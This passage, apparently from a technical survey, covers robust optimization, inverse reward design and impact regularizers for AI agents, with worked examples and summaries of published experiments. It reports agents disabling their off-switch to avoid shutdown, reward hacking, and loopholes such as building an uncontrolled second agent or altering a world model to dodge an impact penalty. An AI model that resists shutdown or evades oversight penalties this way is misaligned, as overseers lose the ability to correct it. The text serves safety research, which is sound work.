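Replacing |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and requiring −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ keeps the problem linear, so an ordinary solver can handle it. The optimum will usually still be at a vertex, but the feasible set will be smaller.

The second sum is a back-off whose size depends on the plan. Large amounts of anything with an uncertain coefficient require a large margin. The largest negative term in PILOT4 is about 53,700, so an uncertainty of 0.1 per cent in its coefficient would require a margin of about 54 for that term alone. A robust optimizer can reduce the margin by choosing a plan with smaller terms.

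### A budget for errors

The interval version protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once, which may be very unlikely. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the designer choose a number Γ, the *budget of uncertainty*, and protect the plan against any Γ of the coefficients taking their worst values. The second sum then includes only the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|. The problem can still be written as a linear program.

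For example, suppose a lorry can carry 1,000 kilograms. Its crates are labelled 20 kilograms each, but any crate may be up to 2 kilograms lighter or heavier. With a budget of Γ, the driver can load n crates if 20n + 2Γ ≤ 1,000. The last column below assumes that each crate is equally likely to be 2 kilograms too light or too heavy, independently of the others.

| Budget Γ | Crates loaded | Chance of overloading |
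|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44% |
| 10 | 49 | 8% |
| 20 | 48 | 0.1% |
| Every crate | 45 | 0% |

Leaving two crates behind removes nearly all of the risk, and leaving three more removes the last 0.1 per cent. Bertsimas and Sim proved that when n errors are independent and symmetric, a budget of Γ keeps the chance of breaking the constraint to at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For 48 crates and a budget of 20, this bound is 1.6 per cent, which is well above the true figure, but the formula holds for any errors of this kind. The budget needed for a given bound grows only with the square root of n, so a budget of 372 keeps the chance below 0.1 per cent even with 10,000 uncertain coefficients.

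All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If the warehouse's scale reads 2 kilograms too low, every crate is 2 kilograms heavier than recorded, and a lorry with 48 of them carries 1,056 kilograms. The budget doesn't account for a common cause of error automatically, so a designer who suspects one has to add it to the uncertainty set.

People who skip this modelling can get poor plans from otherwise correct programs. In *DAOpt*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) had language models write optimization programs from a description and past data, then tested the resulting plans on new data. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated average values as certain, its plans met all the constraints in 27 per cent of the tests and did worse than predicted in 73 per cent. When it had instructions and software for robust optimization, its plans met all the constraints in 68 per cent and did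 worse than predicted in 8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the model produced a valid solution to only 11 per cent of the problems the first way and 36 per cent the second. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that, without the software, models often planned for only one scenario that looked bad, which gives no protection against a different scenario that is worse for the resulting plan.

### Worst-case rewards

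An optimizer can turn an uncertain objective into an uncertain constraint by maximizing a number t that the total reward must reach under every reward function in the uncertainty set. The resulting policy has the highest worst-case total reward.

Karwowski and colleagues solved this problem for the set of all rewards that lie within an angle θ of the proxy and have the same length. If p is the component of a policy's occupancy measure in the direction of the proxy, and q is the length of the component perpendicular to it, the best policy maximizes

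p − q tan θ.

The formula penalizes anything the policy does that the proxy doesn't account for, and the penalty grows with the designer's doubt about the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that every local maximum is global, so a training method cannot get stuck at a wrong corner. However, they tested only their early-stopping rule in experiments.

In the four-cornered example, the proxy was x + 0.5y and the true objective was x + 2y, which are 37 degrees apart. If the true objective could be anything within that angle of the proxy, the point with the best worst case is (2.67, 1.33), partway along an edge. Its true value is 5.33, compared with 5 at the proxy's optimum. Early stopping gave a different point, (2.33, 1.67), because it measures progress from the starting point, (1, 1), while the worst-case calculation measures reward from (0, 0). If the worst-case calculation also measured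 reward from (1, 1), it would give (2.33, 1.67) too.

More recent work uses other uncertainty sets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the set of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. In its experiments, policies trained on the worst reward in this set had better worst-case results than policies trained with the occupancy-based method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their training was more stable.

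*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It treats the score r of each response as a probability distribution and looks for the least favourable alternative distribution, with a charge of β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The resulting score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). If β is 1, a response with a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a score of 1, while one with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about 2.4, so training favors the safer response. A larger β reduces the deduction.

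Deducting for uncertainty protects against errors only where the reward model is uncertain. If the model gives a nonsensical response a high score with a small σ, the deduction is also small. This can easily happen with a kind of response that was missing from the training data, unless the method for estimating σ produces a large σ for unfamiliar responses.

### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find out where a reward is unreliable. Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and tests it on both. The reward is good evidence of what she wants on those surfaces, but if the robot later comes to lava, it is no evidence of what she wants there, because any value for lava would have passed her tests.

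In their model, the true reward for a path is w·φ, where φ counts features such as the number of cells of each terrain, and w is a vector of weights. Let φ̃ be the average features of a robot that follows the engineer's proxy in the training environment. The model assumes that an engineer with true weights w writes this proxy with a probability proportional to exp(βw·φ̃), where β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the proxy is then proportional to

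P(w)·exp(βw·φ̃)/Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava count is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava then has no effect on either the exponential or Z(w), and it stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself change what the robot does. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the direct path crosses two cells of lava, and a detour reduces the reward by 0.6. The average weight on lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the direct path. In the worst case, crossing the lava reduces the reward by 2, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled weights from the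 distribution and chose the path whose lowest reward across the samples was highest.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated world where 5 per cent of the cells were lava, although the training maps had none. Robots that took the proxy reward literally often went into the lava. Robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when they received 50 raw measurements of each cell and had no indicator for lava. Both kinds did worse when the engineer first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target and discard the information that the cell was unusual.

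A robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. The method also fails if none of the rewards under consideration is close to the true one. For instance, if the robot saw only the colour of each cell, a weighted sum of red, green and blue would be unlikely to express what the engineer wants. The researchers suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the engineer.

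### Asking which side effects are allowed

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions a robot should ask its user. In their example, the robot must turn off a switch in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. It knows that it may change some features of its environment, such as its own position, and must never change certain others, the locked features. It has no instructions about the rest, and treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. The robot finds its best safe plan with the linear program for occupancies, by setting the occupancy to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

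Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which ones matter. It plans as if it could change all the unknown features, and the fastest route dirties the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives a route that moves a box and opens a door. The robot keeps locking the features that its plans would change, and finds four relevant ones: the carpet, two boxes and a door. No optimal plan would change the third box or another door, whatever the user allowed.

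Suppose the user will answer only one query, about two features. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Route | Permission needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1 and door | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2 and door | 7 |
| Around both boxes | Door | 5 |
| Long detour | None | 0 |

The worst case is the same for every query, because the user might refuse everything and leave the robot with the detour. Zhang and colleagues instead compare queries by *regret*, the most that the robot could lose by not having asked a different question. If the robot asks about the carpet and the door, it loses the most when the user would have allowed box 1 and the door but not the carpet. It then gets 5 when it could have had 8, a regret of 3. Asking about the carpet and box 1 has a regret of 8, and any query that omits the carpet has a regret of 10. The robot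 should therefore ask about the carpet and the door, the query with the lowest regret.

This scheme needs a safe plan to fall back on. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot doesn't know of one. The robot then asks questions until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it orders the questions to keep their expected number low.

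The robot can lock only the features in its own description of the world. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that might be frightened or get out through an open door. If the robot's model leaves out the cat, the robot will neither protect it nor ask about it.

### The workshop's worst case

The workshop has ten hours to divide between output (a) and upkeep (b), and its proxy is a. Suppose the designer is unsure how much an hour of output is worth and plans for any value between 0.5 and 1.5. The worst case is 0.5a, which is still maximized at (10, 0). The uncertainty set covers only the value of output, so robust optimization still assigns no hours to upkeep.

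Now suppose the designer suspects that upkeep matters and takes the objective to be a + θb, with θ anywhere between 0 and 2. Since b cannot be negative, the worst case is always θ = 0, where upkeep is worthless. The optimizer again maximizes a alone and chooses (10, 0).

The result changes if the designer measures upkeep relative to its present level of five hours, so that the objective is a + θ(b − 5). When upkeep is below five hours, the worst case is θ = 2, so each missing hour lowers the objective by 2. When upkeep is above five hours, the worst case is θ = 0.

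| Plan (a, b) | Worst case of a + θb | Worst case of a + θ(b − 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

The optimum is now (5, 5), which is also the true optimum. The worst case equals a − 2·max(0, 5 − b), which applies the linear penalty on lost upkeep with a weight of 2. The weight again has to exceed 1 to protect any upkeep.

For a single value of θ, subtracting 5θ lowers every plan's score by the same amount and leaves the plans' order unchanged. The subtraction matters only because finding the worst case requires comparing scores across different values of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem with their robots and concluded that "rewards need a reference point". They tried several, including the robot's initial state and the average features of its behaviour in training. The training average worked best, probably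 because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

Regret has a built-in reference, because it compares each plan with the best plan for the same θ. With θ between 0 and 2, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is (5, 5), whichever of the two objectives the designer uses. This matches the true optimum only by coincidence. With θ between 0 and 1.5, minimizing the maximum regret gives (6.67, 3.33), while optimizing the worst case relative to five hours still gives (5, 5).

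Choosing a reference level also requires judging what is acceptable. If the machines were already wearing out with five hours of upkeep a day, a plan that guarantees five hours would let the wear continue.

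## Impact regularizers for learned agents

In the workshop, a penalty for falling below the current five hours of upkeep led the robust optimizer to the true optimum. But the designer had to suspect that upkeep mattered before writing that penalty. An *impact regularizer* extends the penalty to changes an agent makes to the world in general, so nobody has to list what needs protecting.

Most versions share one form. At each step the agent receives

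R(s) − λ·d(s; s′),

where R is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

### The first proposals

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world may reflect what people want. They also suggested learning an impact regularizer across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

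*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; dated 2015) is about far more powerful systems. The AI it describes maximizes u − μR, where u is its goal and R is now the penalty. The goal u has an upper limit that the AI can almost reach without much difficulty, while R has no upper limit, so no gain in u can offset the penalty for an enormous impact.

The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a definite probability, the start signal passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If X means that the signal arrives, one version of the penalty is

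R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where V is a list of values for billions of varied quantities, and the maximum is over all such lists. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Nobody needs to care about these quantities for their own sake. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI heavily for accidents. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then swings a close election partly because of what they ate. The AI could not have foreseen this, so the probabilities hardly change and the penalty stays small.

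Armstrong and Levinstein also had to explain how such an AI could do anything important. In one scheme, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each assumes that the other is switched off. The first calculates the horizontal coordinate. It expects the laser to miss without a vertical coordinate, so it predicts that it will have almost no impact. The second does the same with the vertical coordinate, and together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

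### If nothing else changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows what a perfect impact regularizer would achieve. Let J be the attributes that the proxy mentions and K the rest, and let K⁰ be the starting values of the rest. The designer uses the proxy

Ũ(J) = U(J, K⁰),

which is the true objective with every unmentioned attribute frozen. *Proposition 2* states that if the robot keeps K at K⁰, the proxy equals the true objective in every state it visits. The proof is a single substitution, and it follows that every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

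In the workshop, a robot that holds upkeep at five hours can raise output only by using the three idle hours. It stops at (5, 5), which happens to be the true optimum. If the workshop had started at (2, 8), with no idle hours, the same robot could not have raised output. The true objective would have stayed at 4.24, although moving three hours from upkeep to output would have raised it to 4.47. Freezing the unmentioned attributes prevents losses but also rules out trades that people would have welcomed.

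The proposition leaves out the hard part, which is how a robot can hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. An impact regularizer replaces the missing list with the measure d, so it works only as well as d tracks the attributes people would have listed.

### Pushing a vase aside or breaking it

The simplest measure is *state distance*, which might count the features of the world that differ from the baseline. Amodei and colleagues warned that the result depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan counts as unchanging if the designer describes it as "on", but as constantly changing if the designer gives the position of each blade.

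Later measures ask what the agent could still do. Define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over policies. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three measures of this kind:

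- *Unreachability* is 1 − reach(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.
- *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states x, of max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0). It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states.
- *Attainable utility* is the average of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)| over a set of auxiliary reward functions, where Vᵢ is the most that the agent could earn from that state if it were pursuing reward i.

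Suppose a vase blocks a corridor and can be in place, aside or broken. The robot can move an intact vase in one step or break it in one step, and nobody can repair it. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | To in place | To aside | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Aside | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the baseline, the vase is in place. Breaking it lowers the reachability of "in place" by 1 and of "aside" by 0.9, so the relative reachability penalty is 1.9/3, or 0.63. Pushing it aside lowers only the reachability of "in place", by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.03. For attainable utility, we can use three auxiliary rewards, one for each state, that give 1 when that state is reached. The changes in attainable utility then equal the changes in reachability, but the penalty counts increases as well as decreases.

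Suppose also that the robot earns 10 for walking straight through the vase, 9 for pushing it aside first, and 7 for taking a detour without touching it, and that the penalty applies once.

| Measure | Penalty for pushing aside | Penalty for breaking | Weights λ at which the robot pushes the vase aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| State distance | 1 | 1 | None |
| Unreachability | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 to 20 |
| Relative reachability | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.7 to 60 |
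| Attainable utility | 0.07 | 0.67 | 1.7 to 30 |

State distance penalizes moving the vase as much as breaking it, so the robot either smashes the vase or takes the detour. With the other three measures, the robot behaves sensibly over a wide range of penalty weights.

The unreachability penalty fails when the task itself is irreversible. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which brings the penalty to its maximum of 1. It could then set the kitchen on fire without increasing the penalty. Relative reachability was designed to fix this, because a burnt kitchen makes many more states unreachable than a broken egg does.

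If every state counts equally, the fix is weak because each further breakage adds less to the penalty. With many vases like the one above and no discounting, breaking the first makes two thirds of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.67. Breaking a second makes two thirds of the remaining states unreachable and adds only 0.22. By the tenth vase the penalty is above 0.9999, so smashing another ninety adds less than 0.0001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. This would help, but it brings back part of the work the regularizer was supposed to save.

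### Comparing with the start, or with doing nothing

The baseline was obvious in the corridor because nothing moved unless the robot moved it. When the environment also changes on its own, there are three common choices of baseline, and each gives the agent an unwanted incentive.

The *starting-state* baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains it, so relative reachability penalizes the robot as if it had destroyed the dish itself. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. They call this *interference*, meaning that the agent prevents changes that people or nature would have made.

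The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But if the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it, the rescued vase counts as a deviation because the vase is broken in the baseline. With the numbers from the corridor, relative reachability penalizes the robot by 0.03 at every step, because a broken vase is now one step away. Attainable utility penalizes it by 0.67, the same as for breaking a vase that would have survived. The robot can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

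The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in only its latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in the latest step, so the robot is never penalized for breaking it.

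The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty then compares two predictions, one that starts with the agent's action and one that starts with doing nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the stepwise baseline, shows how much a rollout can matter. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and disabling it then is worth 249, so without a rollout the penalty is only 1. With a rollout, the agent never disables the switch in the prediction that starts with doing nothing, so the penalty is close to 250.

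### When undoing an effect is good

Even with rollouts, a stepwise baseline can fail to make an agent prevent the delayed effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. With an inaction baseline, it would close the door, because the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed at home.

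Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline. The designer can stop the robot from putting a rescued vase back on the belt by continuing to reward it for as long as the vase is safe.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three problems with that answer. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper proposes separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause, so that the agent leaves alone the effects of achieving its goal, such as the vase surviving, but may undo the effects of the steps it took to get there, such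 as the door being open. This requires a causal model of the environment and, so far, a task with a definite goal.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest, as a compromise, comparing each plan with doing nothing over a limited period. The robot would still close the door, but it would have no reason to reverse something it did years ago. Reversing it could do serious harm if people had come to depend on it.

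### Tests in small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested their own method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), in five gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Its reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ·Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most that the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary reward i after that action. The division makes the size of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. There were 30 of them, drawn at random, so they contained no information about what the designers wanted.

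Each gridworld had one tempting side effect: permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. All the agents in the table except the one with no penalty could predict the consequences of their actions exactly.

| Agent | Baseline | What it penalizes | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
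| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | None |
| AUP variant | Starting state | Any change | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP variant | Inaction | Any change | Vase |
| AUP variant | Stepwise inaction | Decreases only | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Decreases only | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Crate, person, off-switch |

The failures match the theory well. The starting-state baseline led the agent to interfere with the pallet, and both agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back. Penalizing only decreases did not protect the off-switch, because staying on increases what an agent can achieve. This is Turner and colleagues' main reason for penalizing increases as well. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized increases, so the results support those two choices more than they support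 AUP over relative reachability.

A version of AUP that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test for the reason shown in the 250-to-249 example. The random auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly well, and five were enough. Turner and colleagues think this is because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with all three measures of what an agent can still do. With relative reachability and attainable utility, agents interfered with the sushi under the starting-state baseline, and with most versions of these measures they put the vase back under the inaction baseline. Neither problem appeared with the stepwise baseline. Unreachability failed with every baseline in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Every push was irreversible, so the penalty for wedging the box into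 a corner was no larger than the penalty for moving it somewhere harmless.

Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, but Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The two studies handled delayed effects differently, so success on this test may depend on implementation details.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score, which measured what the designers wanted. A designer would not have that score outside an experiment. The results therefore show that a good weight exists in these small worlds, but not that a designer could find it without the score.

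### Rewarding the ability to do other tasks

The future-tasks method, from the 2020 paper with the shopping robot, starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that someone may want the agent to do another job in the same place. If it breaks the vase, it can never put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task. At the end of its present task, the bonus is

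β·Σᵢ F(i)·E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where task i is to reach state i, F(i) is the probability of that task, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from state s, and β is a weight.

On its own, this bonus encourages interference, since the robot can do more future tasks involving sushi if nobody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then gets no credit for being better placed than it would have been in s′. They prove that in a deterministic world, doing nothing earns the largest possible bonus, so the bonus by itself gives no reason to interfere. The proof does not cover worlds with random events.

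In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose β = 1 and each of the three vase states is equally likely to be the future task. The bonus is then 0.93 if the vase is in place, 0.90 if it has been pushed aside and 0.30 if it is broken. Pushing the vase aside therefore reduces the bonus by 0.03, and breaking it reduces the bonus by 0.63. These reductions equal the relative reachability penalties in the corridor example.

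The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins among boxes and can ruin up to two or three of them.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
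| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the full method avoided every problem. The neural network made larger worlds feasible, but agents using it still caused about a third of the possible damage in the last one. Here the researchers set β to the largest value that still let the agent do its task, a rule that a designer could follow. The exact agents had to earn the full task reward, and the neural-network agents at least 90 per cent of it.

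### A larger test: SafeLife

Results from gridworlds with a few dozen states provide little evidence about whether these methods scale up. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark, which scores agents on both reward and side effects. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it, and the damage may keep spreading. The benchmark therefore keeps the simulation running for a while after the agent stops and averages over that period, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains.

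In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to this setting. They could not learn many random auxiliary rewards in a world with billions of states, so they used one. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize that number and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells, which were not part of the task reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

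| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO without a penalty | Reward, relative to the same |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they vary a lot between tasks and can vary within one. When the researchers later tried many settings on the first task, their default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than the earlier 28 per cent. The main comparison also tested agents on the same eight environments they had trained in. In the later trials, some agents met a new environment in every episode, and even the worst AUP settings caused less damage than PPO.

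A simple penalty on distance from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP in the two static tasks other than the first, but it also reduced reward more. In the task where new cells keep appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually received no reward. A simple distance penalty can therefore be a reasonable choice when only the agent changes the world.

Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but the results with four or eight of them in SafeLife surprised Turner and colleagues, who called for better ways to interpret what the agent learns. AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO, perhaps because the penalty happened to guide learning.

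### Unsafe inaction, chaos and toxic waste

Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing is not always safe. If a car's driving system does nothing on a motorway, the car will probably crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, a car on a winding road would always be about to crash if its driving system did nothing, so the system receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car. Designers can replace inaction with a policy they know is safe, such as following the road, but someone has to write that policy for each kind of task. Rollouts have a similar fault. If a robot jumps and the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards, the prediction leaves out the landing.

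A second difficulty is chaos. In a world where small causes have large effects, every action changes the weather somewhere, so an agent that can predict this will see a huge impact in everything it does. If the impact penalty has a high weight, the agent will stay still, but if the weight is low enough to let it act, it may also accept real damage. Lindner and colleagues support Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. The agent barely changes the probability of rain in a distant city, because many other disturbances also affect the weather. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method for making this comparison.

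The most serious objection is that the size of an impact does not measure its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It will prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of oxygen. Increasing the penalty's weight might make the AI shut the plant down, but no weight would make it prefer the oxygen. The AI would also avoid beneficial side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example from Armstrong, in which an AI notices that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this is a far greater impact than killing everyone on Earth.

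Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to be based on what people care about, but argue that it may still be easier to learn than human values as a whole. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, a cautious designer can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is. The measure can also rely on proxies. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but removing it would surely affect something they do care about. The measure needs to be accurate only for small impacts, as long as it steers the agent away from large ones.

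This is a fair reply to the problem of the orbits, since people can agree that ending humanity is the larger impact. It helps less with the chemical plant, where the AI must choose between two moderate effects and needs to know which is poisonous.

### Can a capable agent get round the penalty?

AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Armstrong found, in which the agent builds a second agent and doesn't control it. The second agent can gain a great deal of power without changing what the first can do, so the first agent's penalty is small. Penalties that count only decreases, such as relative reachability, don't have this loophole. But they allow the agent to gain power directly, and a powerful enough agent could do great damage and still be able to reach almost any state. Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables would include the second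 agent's effects, because they measure the world regardless of which agent changed it.

An agent also has to estimate its impact using its own model of the world. Naiff and Goel point out that it could lower the penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered this too, and were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI that wants to have a low impact should want the same for its future versions. They also warned that many AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a small one. Making each AI indifferent to the others deals with that case, but they called this a patch, not a general solution.

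Even with a perfect measure of impact, someone has to choose the penalty's weight. The natural method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who lowers it a million times without effect, and whose next step takes the AI straight from doing nothing to dangerous behaviour. The workshop's linear penalty produced a similar jump, with upkeep falling from five hours to none as the weight passed 1.

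### Impact penalties for language models

Naiff and Goel suggested training a language model on people's ratings of how much impact its actions have. They regard ChatGPT's refusals as a crude version of this, in which refusing is equivalent to doing nothing. A model trained this way might also learn to exploit mistakes in the ratings.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the AUP penalty to language-model agents without further training. In their tests on text adventure games, five smaller models scored each action available to the agent. The penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores for the least harmful action. The penalty's weight rose after a violation and fell otherwise, much like the adjustable weights of the Lagrangian approach. In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent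 and earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15 per cent, violations fell to 12.7 per cent with no apparent loss of points. With a target of 5 per cent, they fell to 6.2 per cent and the agent earned 39.5 points, not much more than the 35.0 it earned by always choosing the least harmful action.

Each of the five models checks for one kind of violation, such as harm or dishonesty, and the weight can adjust only if violations are detected. The method therefore keeps AUP's formula, but in practice it is closer to a penalty on named harms.

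## Impact regularizers compared with the engineering methods

The workshop is small enough to work out exactly what a penalty on all change does. Suppose the designer no longer singles out upkeep and instead penalizes any departure from the starting plan, which has 2 hours of output and 5 of upkeep. The optimizer maximizes

a − λ(|a − 2| + |b − 5|).

Each of the three idle hours put into output adds 1 to the proxy and λ to the penalty. Further hours come from upkeep, so each one changes both output and upkeep and adds 2λ to the penalty.

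| Weight λ | Best plan (a, b) | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (10, 0) | 3.16 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | (5, 5) | 4.47 |
| Above 1 | (2, 5), no action | 3.65 |

With a mid-range weight, the optimizer stops at the true optimum, even though nobody specified that upkeep matters. It stops there because harmful growth changes two quantities, while harmless growth changes only one.

### How the useful range disappears

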